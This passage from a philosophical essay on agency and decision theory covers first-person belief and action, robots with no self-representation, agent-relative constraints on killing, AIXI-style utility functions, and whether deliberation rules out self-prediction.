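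Ofra Magidor's work suggests an objection to the first step. Paralysis or weakness of will can stop someone from acting whatever she believes and desires, so by this standard hardly any explanation is complete. If we set such obstacles aside, a sceptic can say that François's belief that he isn't François is another of them.

Daniel Morgan objects to the second step, using an idea from Ruth Millikan. She suggests that each of us may have an "active self-name", a mental name for the person whose body we know how to move directly. Such a name always refers to the same person, so it isn't an indexical. If François thinks of himself under his active self-name, believing that he isn't François amounts to believing that he isn't himself, which may not make sense.

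This seems a good reply for François's private thoughts, but a weaker one for the verdict about C. Anyone who has read the plan can use the name "C", and C herself can doubt that she is C. Even if she has an active self-name, she still has to connect it with the name in the plan. So Bermúdez's argument may fail for action in general but still apply when the verdict identifies the agent by a public name or a room number.

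Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre discuss why François ducks but Anaïs runs for help. Ninan points out that *ducking*, unlike *François ducks*, is something they can both do, so a difference in abilities doesn't explain why only François does it. Torre imagines that Anaïs can magically make François duck but doesn't know it. *François ducks* is then in her inventory too, but she still runs for help. Torre concludes that an agent must believe that the action is one of her own.

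Cappelen and Dever reply that people often do things they don't believe they can do, such as finishing an ultramarathon after losing all hope of finishing. They think habit can explain why one person uses an ability and another doesn't. Anaïs, for example, is not in the practice of doing magic. This is a fair answer to Torre, whose argument requires the belief to be necessary for acting. It doesn't help with the two robots, because they are identical machines in their first trial and their habits don't differ.

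Matthew Babb and others defend first-person thought by appealing to how deliberation works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that practical reasoning is about what one will do, and that it ends in an intention one fulfils only by doing the thing oneself. "François ducks" answers a question about François, but it doesn't by itself settle what the person deliberating will do, even if that person is François.

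This reply is the most relevant to the choice rule, because line 4 is supposed to end a deliberation. But the encyclopedia notes that an intention could also have the form "to duck", with no subject. The options in the umbrella case already look like this. The woman chooses between *taking* the umbrella and *leaving* it, and once she has the two numbers she can simply take it. The intention is hers because she forms it and it moves her arm, and she doesn't also have to appear in its content.

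### A device that acts on its own verdict

Cappelen and Dever describe a robot, Robbie, that has no first-person thoughts. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and GPS signals to build a map of its surroundings, which includes Robbie as one object among many, labeled "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between R and the book, and moves the book with Robbie's appendages. Cappelen and Dever think Robbie acts in the full sense once it also has goals of its own. They accept that one could call its use of "R" first-personal, but only by defining first-personal beliefs as whatever beliefs bring about action. That definition would make the claim they reject, that action requires first-personal beliefs, trivially true.

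We can simplify the machine further and put one in room L and another in room R. Each computes the best plan, which is for L to press and R to wait. The builder connects one machine's arm to the output for L and the other's to the output for R. When each machine is in the room it was wired for, they score 10, although neither represents itself. If someone swaps them, the one in R presses, the one in L waits, and they score 0. Neither has a false belief about where it is, because it has no such beliefs, and neither can correct the mistake.

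Light sensors would solve this. Suppose that L is bright and R is dark, and the builder makes each device use the output for L if its sensor detects light and the output for R if it doesn't. They now score 10 whichever device is in which room. The sensor only has to detect light. It doesn't have to report that *this device* is in the light, because the sensor is in the same room as its device.

So the minimal self the rule needs is a controller whose verdict causes it to act, with a reliable link between the controller and its own entry in the plan. It doesn't need to think of itself as "I". This may be closer to Lewis's view than it looks. According to *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), he took self-ascription to be basic, rather than a matter of picking out a self and ascribing a property to it as one might to somebody else.

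The agent needs more if it has to work out its own place in the plan. A robot without a sensor can't calculate 5 − q and 5q unless it has probabilities for being in L and in R, although a designer could calculate 5/6 in advance and build that in. If someone crosses the sensor cables so that each device gets its light reading from the other room, the devices score 0 again. To find the fault, a device would have to keep track of which readings came from its own room. Perry needed something similar in front of the mirror. He had full control of his hands and his cart, but he thought the torn sack he saw was someone else's.

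## Can it make an outcome worse that I was the one who caused it?

For the two robots, only the joint score counted, so it made no difference which of them pressed its button. People often care who performs an action, especially a killing. Nathan Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* describes a case in which the Mafia is certain to kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth, and killing the sixth is certain to stop them. If the ranking counts only deaths, the choice rule requires you to kill, but many people think you must not. Philosophers use the term "constraint" for a rule that forbids an action whatever the consequences. The difficult cases for consequentialists are those in which breaking a constraint once would prevent other people from breaking it several times.

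Bernard Williams made a related objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), using two stories. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. In the second story, Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty inhabitants shot. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, all twenty will die.

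A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams disagreed about George but thought that Jim probably should shoot. In both cases, he objected to how easily utilitarians reach the answer. They compare what Jim does with what the captain does if Jim declines only by the number of deaths, and they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what *we* do. Williams thought this an attack on people's integrity, because it requires George to set aside the convictions he lives by whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best results.

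Atkinson (2001), in *What Else Could I Do?*, traces the difference to what the agent intends. Four castaways draw straws, and three of them kill and eat the loser, Bob, to survive. If Bob were on one island and the other three on another, a rescuer who could reach only one island would save the three without qualms. Bob would still die, but the rescuer wouldn't be seeking his death. Atkinson argues that the castaways do seek it, and that they thereby define themselves as beings for whom such a killing is fitting. It isn't obvious that they define themselves this way, since someone can kill as a last resort and still think that killing is fitting for nobody. But for both Atkinson and Williams, it matters who does the deed as well as who controls the result.

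### Counting the act as part of its outcome

Consequentialists who want to accept constraints usually begin by counting more as part of an act's outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The outcome of killing the sixth stranger then includes both the death and the fact that you killed someone, so a ranking of outcomes can treat a killing as worse than other deaths.

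Suppose each death counts as −1 and each killing adds a further −5. If you could save five people from drowning only by killing someone, killing would total −6 and letting them drown −5, so the rule forbids killing. In the Mafia case, however, killing the sixth person totals −6 and refusing totals −30. The penalty for killing now applies to both options, and a larger penalty would only widen the gap. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, remarks that it doesn't help here to suppose that murders are worse than murders.

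We could instead say that *this* agent's killings are especially bad. Schroeder imagines that Franz can stop Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. If Franz's murder is worse than the other two together, the rule forbids it. But then if Hans could prevent Franz's murder by committing one himself, Hans ought to do so. Nothing about Franz justifies treating his murder as worse, since Schroeder "pulled him out of a hat" and could as easily have picked Hans or Jens.

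### Hans, Franz and Jens

Howard turns Schroeder's case into a short derivation. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans kills, H & F the outcome in which Hans and Franz both kill, and so on. Let > mean "is better than", on a ranking that is the same for everyone.

1. J & F > H. Hans must not kill even to stop Jens and Franz from killing, so his killing has to be the worse outcome.
2. H > H & F. Adding a killing always makes things worse.
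3. J & F > H & F. This follows from lines 1 and 2, because "better than" is transitive.
4. H & F > J. Jens must not kill to stop Hans and Franz, for the same reason as in line 1.
5. J > J & F. Again, adding a killing makes things worse.
6. H & F > J & F. This follows from lines 4 and 5.

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, since two outcomes can't each be better than the other.

No choice of weights would help. Let h, j and f be the badness of a killing by Hans, Jens and Franz, and suppose that we can add them. Line 1 then requires h > j + f, and line 4 requires j > h + f. Adding these gives h + j > h + j + 2f, which is possible only if f is negative. So the ranking could forbid both Hans and Jens from killing only if it were a good thing for Franz to kill.

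### A ranking for each agent

The usual solution is to replace the single ranking with a separate one for each person. Line 3 becomes "J & F is better *relative to Hans* than H & F", and line 6 becomes "H & F is better *relative to Jens* than J & F". These claims no longer contradict each other, just as the brother and sister with one umbrella could rank the outcomes differently without either being mistaken.

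Avoiding a contradiction is not the only reason for the change. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe does, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. This builds Williams's point about responsibility into the ranking.

Ranking an agent's own killings as worse than other people's also lets us apply the expected-utility formula to a constraint. Seth Lazar recasts his own non-consequentialist theory in this form to work out what it requires when information is imperfect. Suppose that Franz counts his own killings as −100 and anyone else's as −1. He should not kill one person to prevent two killings by others, but he should to prevent 101. He should also accept a 0.5% chance of killing someone if that would prevent one certain killing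 by someone else, because 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, which is less than 1. Someone who thinks this too lenient can raise the 100, but an absolute constraint would require one killing by Franz to be worse than *any* number by others. If it is also wrong for Franz to kill once now to stop himself from killing twice next year, his ranking has to vary with time as well.

The repair answers only part of Williams's complaint. George can now give extra weight to his own part in making weapons, but his convictions are still weighed against other considerations. Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard object that the ranking gives the wrong reason for not killing, since it appeals to the agent's wish not to be a killer when the reason should come from the victim. Defenders reply that the victim's value could be *why* the agent ought to prefer not to kill. That seems right, although it means that the ranking reflects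 a reason that comes from the victim's value and doesn't supply the reason itself.

Schroeder also questions whether we understand "better relative to Hans" at all. It can't mean "better *for* Hans", because then the rule would be egoism, and keeping a promise is often worse for the person who keeps it. If it is only a technical term for whatever relation gives the right verdicts, we could as well call it "more orange relative to Hans". A theory on which each of us should produce what is most orange relative to us would give the same verdicts, but nobody would find it compelling.

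Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that the change also gives up what made consequentialism attractive, the idea that it is always permissible for anyone to bring about the most good. Suppose "good" means "good relative to me" whenever someone uses it. Hans can then truly say, "It is always permissible for me to bring about the most good." But Franz thinks that Hans must not kill to stop Franz and Jens from killing. Franz's own ranking makes killings by Franz especially bad, so by that ranking it would be best if Hans killed. Franz therefore has to say that Hans ought to do less than the best. This problem remains even though each of them can truly say the sentence about himself, just as anyone who says "I am here now" speaks truly, but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now.

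One reply is that "better relative to Hans" means "what Hans has more reason to prefer". We already understand preferences of this type. If a rescuer can save only one of two groups of drowning people, a mother ought to prefer that he save the group with her child in it, even if the other group is somewhat larger and he ought to save that one. This seems a good answer to the charge that the term is meaningless. But it replaces the original principle, "do what is best", with a different one, "do what you have most reason to prefer", which, as Benjamin Sachs points out, non-consequentialists can accept too.

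### One ranking, with the killer presented as "I"

Howard keeps a single agent-neutral ranking and changes what it ranks. He starts from subjective consequentialism, which requires an agent to do what has the best expected outcome from her own point of view. In his example, Lois Lane learns that aliens are about to destroy the world, and her phone has enough charge for one call. She can call Superman or Clark Kent, whom she knows as an office worker, and she doesn't realise that they are the same man. Howard assigns 10 to Superman's arrival and 1 to Clark's, and Lois thinks each call is 99% likely to bring the man she has in mind:

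EU(call Superman) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91

EU(call Clark) = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09

She should call Superman, although the same man would arrive either way. So two outcomes that represent the same event can differ in value because they present it to her differently.

In a second example, a grocery store has chosen you and several others to win a month's groceries. You are already rich. When only you and a woman in the next queue are left, the store announces that one prize remains. You judge that it would be better if she got it and that you should decline. But you have been looking in a mirror, and the woman is you. Like Perry with his shopping cart, you were thinking about the right person without knowing it was you. You assigned different values to "I get the prize" and "she gets the prize", although they were the same event.

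Howard treats killing in the same way. When Franz wonders whether to kill, the outcome he considers is the one he would express as "I kill". Call it I(F), and call the outcome in which Franz is presented as someone else F. Howard assumes that first-person thoughts are private, meaning that only Franz can think of Franz in this way. I(F) can therefore be an outcome of Franz's choices only. Hans chooses between I(H) and J & F, Jens between I(J) and H & F, and Franz between I(F) and H & J. The following ranking, which is the same for everyone, forbids all three from killing:

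H & J = H & F = J & F > I(H) = I(J) = I(F)

In the derivation, line 1 becomes J & F > I(H). Line 2 is still about H, so they no longer combine to give line 3, and the argument for line 6 fails in the same way. I(F) never gives Hans a reason to kill, however bad it is, because it is never one of his possible outcomes. The *effects* of Franz's action are still public. Howard compares I(F) with happiness, which only one person can feel but which, for a utilitarian, counts in everyone's decisions.

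Klaus, a bystander, thinks that one killing by Franz is better than two killings by Hans and Jens. Combined with Howard's ranking, this has the odd consequence that F is better than I(F), although they are the same killing. Howard accepts this and compares the two outcomes to a beautiful and an ugly painting of the same landscape, to show that representations can differ in value when what they represent doesn't. The comparison makes the view easier to understand but gives little reason to accept it, since someone deciding whether to kill a stranger is usually worried about the stranger, not about a representation.

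Another worry is that Franz has known all along that he is Franz, so it seems he can't rationally value F and I(F) differently. Lois, likewise, can't rationally value Clark's arrival and Superman's differently once she learns that they are the same person. Howard replies that F and I(F) are never both outcomes for Franz at the same time. F presents Franz as another person, so it can be an outcome for him only while he is confused about who he is. When the confusion ends, F is no longer an outcome he can compare with I(F). Franz can still picture himself from the outside, but Howard distinguishes imagining F from having it as an outcome of one's choice.

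This reply protects Howard's view from inconsistency, which is mainly what he set out to do. But his two examples support the view less than they seem to. Lois values the two arrivals differently because she is missing information, and the difference disappears when she gets it. In the grocery store, you would stop thinking it better for "her" to have the prize as soon as you recognised yourself. A constraint on killing has to apply to people who know who they are, and neither example shows that presentation matters to such people.

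Howard has a better argument that doesn't depend on these cases. Suppose we tell Franz, "It is always wrong that Franz kills," and Franz doubts that he is Franz. If he believes he must either kill someone or let Franz do it, he will conclude that he may kill. To guide him, the constraint has to be "It is always wrong that *you yourself* kill." Deontologists need this first-person element as much as Howard does, so if it is strange to give it moral importance, the strangeness comes from constraints, not consequentialism. Cappelen and Dever might say that some other link between the rule and Franz's body could guide his action, but a rule that only names Franz isn't enough.

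Formally, Howard's view and the agent-relative view are close. The agent-relative view attaches the agent to "better", while Howard's attaches the agent to the outcomes, and he agrees that we can translate between them. He thinks his version is preferable because "good" keeps its ordinary meaning. Its drawback for public policy is that officials can't add up these first-person values, because from an official's point of view someone else committed every killing.

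### Can the rule still exclude anything?

If we can adjust the outcomes and their ranking until they give the verdict we wanted, the choice rule may no longer exclude anything. The encyclopedia describes a way to do this for any moral theory, which is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The rule "do what has the best outcome" then agrees with the theory in every case. James Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty, and compares the two to Celsius and Fahrenheit.

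The procedure can reproduce a great deal, but not everything. Campbell Brown points out that some theories allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, and no ordinary ranking can reproduce that, because some act always ranks highest. One could let the ranking go in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but it is doubtful that this would still be a ranking of better and worse.

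The same problem comes up outside ethics. The online essay *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* discusses someone who wants to climb a mountain. He would turn down an offer to be put on the summit, or to be given the feeling of having climbed it. One commenter suggests that he wants it to be true that he climbs the mountain, and that this can count as a consequence. The author replies that "I follow deontology" could then also be a consequence, and the term would no longer mean anything.

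We can make the charge exact using AIXI, an idealised agent that acts in an unknown environment and receives observations from it. In its original form, AIXI maximises a reward it receives from outside. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a more general framework, in which a utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each history, the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories, finite or infinite. Because a history includes the agent's actions, its utility can depend on them directly.

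This makes it easy to justify any behaviour. For any policy, such as always turning left, we can give the agent 1/2 if its first action follows the policy, 1/4 if its second does, and so on. If the interaction never ends, an agent that always turns left scores 1, the highest possible total, whatever the environment does. So we can't predict anything about how an agent will act if we know only that it maximises the expected utility of its histories.

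We can exclude more by restricting what the utility may depend on. Suppose that Batman refuses to kill the Joker, who keeps escaping from prison and murdering people. His utility function could penalise his inner choice to kill, the sight of his own hands killing, or deaths in the outside world:

| What the function penalises | Batman decides to strangle the Joker, but someone stops him before he moves | Someone else takes control of Batman's hands and strangles the Joker in front of him | The Joker escapes and kills ten people |
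|---|---|---|---|
| **His choice to kill** | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| **His hands killing, as he observes it** | No difference | Worse | No difference |
| **Deaths in the world** | No difference | Worse | Much worse |

The first type of function is the most permissive, since it lets an agent value any choice for its own sake. The second at least requires something to happen that the agent can observe, but it still gives special weight to what Batman does with his own hands, and he could avoid the penalty by closing his eyes. The third, which is what most people have in mind when they call someone a consequentialist, gives Batman a strong reason to kill the Joker.

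Wyeth and Hutter's model places some restrictions even on the first type. They show that some utility functions have no best policy. If an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t, it can always do better by waiting one more step. To guarantee a best policy, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total. A fixed penalty for *ever* killing breaks this condition, because a first killing at step one million reduces the total as much as one at step one. A penalty that starts at 1/2 and halves at each step satisfies the condition, but it is a poor constraint because it falls to 1/1024 by the tenth step. The condition isn't always necessary, since an agent that cares only about never killing has an obvious best policy.

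The charge of emptiness is therefore right about the rule's form, but it doesn't apply once we fix a utility function and use it across many cases. If Batman has the first function, he will refuse to kill, no matter how many people the Joker murders, and he won't give up anything to stop Robin from killing the Joker. If he would give up as much to stop Robin as to avoid killing the Joker himself, we have the wrong function, and he objects to the killing, whoever does it.

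## Can an agent choose an action and also predict it?

If Batman knows that his utility function penalises his own choice to kill, he can apparently predict that he will spare the Joker. But to apply the choice rule he has to compare killing with sparing, and it is hard to see what he has left to decide if he already knows what he will do. Less confident predictions raise a similar difficulty. The woman with the umbrella takes it on half of all mornings, so before she reaches the door she might think she is 50% likely to take it today. It is unclear whether she can still think this while she is deciding. The probability an agent gives to an action she is still deciding about is usually called an act credence, where a credence is a degree of belief.

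Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a deliberating agent should have no act credences, meaning degrees of belief about which of her current options she will choose. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Other people can still predict what she will do, and Levi also allows that she can predict her own later choices.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. If the woman thinks she is 50% likely to take the umbrella, she satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one.

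Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that the weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is false. The woman can be certain that she will either take the umbrella or leave it, which is a prediction about her choice with probability 1. Levi calls this a quibble, but he adds that a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, yet it could happen. Levi's own weak thesis requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility.

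### The betting argument

Decision theorists often use bets to measure credences. If the woman thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, she should pay up to 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and up to 3 for a bet that pays 10. Her betting rate, the highest price she would pay divided by the payout, is 0.3 in both cases. Spohn argued that this method fails for bets on one's own options.

Suppose you can do a, which is worth 0 to you, or b, which is worth 0.3. Someone offers you a bet that costs c and pays 1 if you do a. If you accept the bet and do a, you get 1 − c. If you decline it and do b, you get 0.3. So you should accept whenever

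1 − c > 0.3, or c < 0.7

This limit is the same whether you had expected to do a or thought it very unlikely. It also changes with the payout:

| Payout if you do a | Highest price worth paying | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.97 |

A bigger prize shouldn't raise a credence from 0.4 to 0.97, so the betting rate doesn't measure credence. You were going to do b anyway, so a bet on b is worth buying at any price below the payout, and your rate for b is 1. With payouts of 1, your rates for a and b add up to 1.7, although you can do only one of them.

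Levi bases a further argument on the rate of 1. If betting rates measured your credences, you would be certain that you would do b. Levi thinks that an act you are certain not to perform isn't one of your options, so b would be your only option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the choice rule would never exclude anything. He therefore rejects credences for one's own options that are also meant to set betting rates. He allows that someone could consistently have other act credences, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

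Certainty probably doesn't remove an option in this way. Batman can be certain that he won't kill the Joker and still believe that he would succeed if he chose to. Rabinowicz grants Levi the premise for the sake of argument, but notes that a weaker premise would be less controversial, namely that an act isn't an option for someone who believes she wouldn't do it *even if she deliberated about it*.

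### Can we have credences that we can't bet on?

Rabinowicz objects that the betting argument assumes you will do a once you have accepted the bet. Suppose you think the probability of this is only r, and that otherwise you would do b and lose the price of the bet. Accepting is then worth

r(1 − c) + (1 − r)(0.3 − c) = 0.3 + 0.7r − c

If you would certainly do b after declining, the highest price worth paying is now 0.7r. It falls to 0.35 if you think you have a 50% chance of following through.

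Levi replies that this changes the example. Once the bet is on offer, "accept it and do a" is an option, and you must be sure of carrying out an option if you choose it. Rabinowicz thinks that to find your betting rate we have to consider the bet separately from the act. According to Levi, we can do that only when you aren't deciding whether to do a, and he has no objection to predictions in that case.

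Levi seems to be right about the example, but that doesn't establish the strong thesis. Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates can't measure act credences, because offering you a bet on an act gives you a new motive and so changes how likely you are to do it. He concludes that credences and betting rates can differ. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. This is a good reply, because a drop of water has a temperature even if measuring it with a thermometer warms it.

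Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that wouldn't give you a new motive. You commit to a bet on a at a fixed price c without knowing whether you will have to buy it or sell it. If the payout is 1 and your credence in a is p, buying is worth p − c and selling is worth c − p. One of these is negative unless c equals p, so if you judge the offer by its worse side, you will accept it only when the price matches your credence. Under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty, you would also refuse at any other price. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely ignorant of which side they will get.

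### What act credences might be for

Spohn has a simpler argument for the strong thesis. A decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so there is no point in attributing to her credences about her own acts. Rabinowicz answers that these credences could save her time. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she can reasonably give it less thought.

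Joyce thinks an agent's credences about her own acts help explain how she comes to act. In his model, as described by Liu and Price (2019) in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on an option as it begins to look better than the others, and she has made her decision when she is certain. Joyce thinks this is legitimate because beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. It would be wishful thinking if her confidence had no effect on what she did. These beliefs don't justify the decision, however, and he regards "I am likely to do it, so I should" as a fallacy.

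Act credences can also affect which option looks best. In an example due to Gibbard and Harper, a man can stay where he is or flee to another city. Death is waiting for him in one of the two places, having predicted which he would choose. Let x be the man's credence that he will flee, and suppose he is sure that Death has predicted correctly. His credence that Death is in the other city is then also x. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal formula as

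U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does. Here it is enough to let K say where Death is waiting. If survival is worth 1 and death 0,

U(flee) = 1 − x

U(stay) = x

When x is 0.8, staying looks much better, so the man leans towards staying and x falls. Once x is below 0.5, fleeing looks better, so he leans towards fleeing and x rises. The options look equally good only at x = 0.5. Rabinowicz thinks that a changing act credence explains this instability. Spohn replied that such examples concern the process of deliberation, and that decision theory does not describe this process.

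The reply is less convincing for the absent-minded driver, who faces two identical junctions. As Rabinowicz notes, the driver has to estimate what he does at the other junction to know what will follow from turning at this one. He knows that he reasons the same way at both, so the estimate also applies to the choice he is making now. The two identical robots are in a similar position if each knows that the other is reasoning just as it is. Each needs a probability q that the other will press its button, and q is then also the probability that it will press its own.

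### A chooser who defies the forecast

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If he learns that someone has given one of his possible actions a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that the probability is lower, he does it. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then use it to predict what Bob will do if they show him that very prediction.

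Suppose the question is whether Bob will press a button. If the machine shows him 90%, he won't press it. If it shows him 10%, he will. The man fleeing Death can settle on 50%, where his options are equal, but Bob's rule at 50% is not to press. So the machine can't show him an accurate prediction, even if it has complete information about him and his choice isn't random.

Askell compares this to the halting problem, the result that no computer program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A similar difficulty arises for programs that choose by proving theorems about their own output. In all these cases, the prediction changes what the chooser does. The researchers could still accurately predict Bob's choice if they kept the prediction from him.

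The example therefore shows that we can't always give a free chooser an accurate forecast of his own choice, but it doesn't support the claim that deliberation always excludes prediction. Bob might also try to defy his own predictions, but Askell thinks he might fail because, between forming an intention and acting on it, he may be unable to avoid correctly predicting what he'll do. The example also limits Joyce's point about fallacious reasoning, because if Bob enjoys defying predictions, "they think I'll do it" is a good reason for him not to do it.

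### What happens to the choice rule?

The evidential formula relies on the usual ratio definition of conditional probability, which divides by the act credence P(a). If the strong thesis is true, P(a) has no value. If the agent is certain that she won't do a, P(a) is 0 and the ratio is undefined. For example, Batman is sure that he won't kill the Joker, so he couldn't calculate what to expect if he did, and he needs that number to compare killing with sparing.

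In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) warns that gaps in an agent's credences would cause problems for several foundations of probability theory, including this definition and the standard rule for updating on evidence. He thinks deliberation poses no such threat, because the strong thesis is false.

Those who accept the thesis can instead take conditional probabilities as basic. I can think that a certain mushroom would probably kill me if I ate it, without assigning any probability to my eating it. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of belief by betting, thought it evidently possible to have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". Rabinowicz agrees, and requires only that we could fill in the missing probabilities without contradiction. Richard Jeffrey's original evidential theory doesn't allow missing probabilities for options,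 since it assigns probabilities to options along with everything else. Allowing them would require weaker assumptions, but the evidential formula could stay the same.

Levi thinks that causal decision theory is also in trouble. In the umbrella case, the woman's act credence follows from the overall chance of rain (0.3), the chance if she takes the umbrella (0.5) and the chance if she leaves it (0.1):

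P(take) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5

So if she has no act credence, she can't have all three. The same is true whenever an agent has a credence about some event and thinks that her choice is evidence about it. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, which depends on a link of this kind, isn't a proper decision problem and can't show that causal theory gives different advice from its rivals. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concludes that Newcomb problems are counterexamples to evidential theory. He argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation between her act and the state of the world.

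The thesis would also affect game theory, which often assumes common knowledge that every player is rational. A player then knows that she herself is rational, and if she can work out which moves are rational, she knows that she won't make the others. That knowledge conflicts even with the weak thesis. Rabinowicz proposes assuming only that each player believes that everyone *else* is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. He is less sure how to repair Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, a way for players to coordinate their moves. The argument assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own.

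### Deciding and forecasting

Hájek argues against the thesis with several examples, many of which Liu and Price (2019) quote and answer in *Heart of DARCness*. Suppose you expect to choose between red and white wine this evening, and your credence that you will choose red is 1/2. According to the strong thesis, this credence disappears when you start deliberating and you have a credence again when you finish, although neither change comes from updating on evidence in the standard way. Hájek also imagines that you know a great deal about someone's decision and have formed credences about what they will choose, and then discover that the person is you. Like Perry in the supermarket, you have learned something about who you are. It would be odd if this made you less able to predict the choice, especially since you normally have better evidence about your own choices than onlookers do.

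Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Suppose that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting now that she is 75% confident would be misleading, because she has stopped relying on that figure and hasn't yet replaced it. They think that deliberation is also a kind of updating, about what one will do.

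We could still say that Marple has a credence of 75%, if we mean that her old figure is stored somewhere in her mind. Liu and Price therefore think that much of the dispute is about words. A phone could predict its owner's choices while he was making them. If we counted the man and his phone as a single agent, that agent would have act credences. Defenders of the thesis would say that the phone isn't part of the agent, since it doesn't share responsibility for what he decides.

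Liu and Price also defend a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on how long deliberation takes, using Richard Moran's work on the "transparency" of one's own mind. To say whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about your state of mind. But to say whether you believe it is raining *now*, you look out of the window, so you answer a question about your belief by considering the weather. In the same way, you normally answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do.

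They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each day the owner asks whether he will have toast today, which calls for a decision, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow, which calls for a forecast. He keeps getting the forecast wrong, and after a week the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. While he is still deciding, he has no separate way to answer the question about what he expects. He could look up how often he has ordered toast before, but then he would be studying his own habits as if he were another guest. Liu and Price would answer Hájek's discovery case similarly. When you learn that the person is you and begin to deliberate, you stop relying on your earlier forecast.

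Liu and Price argue that Joyce largely agrees with them, because he holds that a free agent can ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Joyce thinks forming an intention partly consists in forming a belief, whereas Levi and Ramsey don't, but this is mostly a difference in terminology. This reading of Joyce seems right, but the disagreement with Rabinowicz is about more than terminology. Someone who has ordered fish every Friday for years might skip the rest of the menu because she thinks she is unlikely to choose anything else. She is then using evidence about her own choice to decide how to deliberate. Liu and Price could reply that she drops the forecast once she seriously considers the steak, but the forecast has already affected which dishes she considers.

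Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks the best argument for the thesis is about agency, and that Hájek parodies this argument instead of answering it. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, she is deciding whether to run a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she would certainly do the training but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats the two chances alike when deciding, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause her own failure.

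Vavova still considers the 30% relevant, because a smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may choose a method that is almost bound to fail. She therefore holds that deliberation *complicates* prediction, since a poor record can help someone plan without settling whether she will succeed. One way to make this precise is to let the smoker be more confident of success than the known 30% chance, which violates a standard principle linking credences to chances. Another is to treat the smoker's record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

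Vavova is right that the two chances should play different roles in the decision. But the marathon is not a direct test of Spohn and Levi's thesis, which covers what an agent can settle now, such as whether to sign up. Running the marathon also depends on months of later choices about training, and Levi already lets an agent forecast those. Vavova says that easy choices, such as which wine to order, raise no troubling puzzle, but for Spohn and Levi these are ordinary examples of the thesis.

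The two sides have different ideas of what makes an action one's own. For Spohn, Levi, and Liu and Price, my action is whatever I settle by deciding. Ramsey described such an action as something "it is within our power to make true or false", rather than something whose truth we are trying to discover. Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek hold that my action is also an event I can have credences about, although Joyce thinks these credences are unusual because they can make themselves true.

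The choice rule needs the first idea, the self as controller, to determine what the options are. The woman's record gives her a 50% forecast that she will take the umbrella, but she still has to decide whether to take it. The second idea, the self as a person whose behaviour can be predicted, matters when something she cares about depends on what someone like her would do, as it does for the absent-minded driver and the man fleeing Death. In that case she both settles what happens and can try to predict what she will do.

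## Are my later actions mine to choose now?

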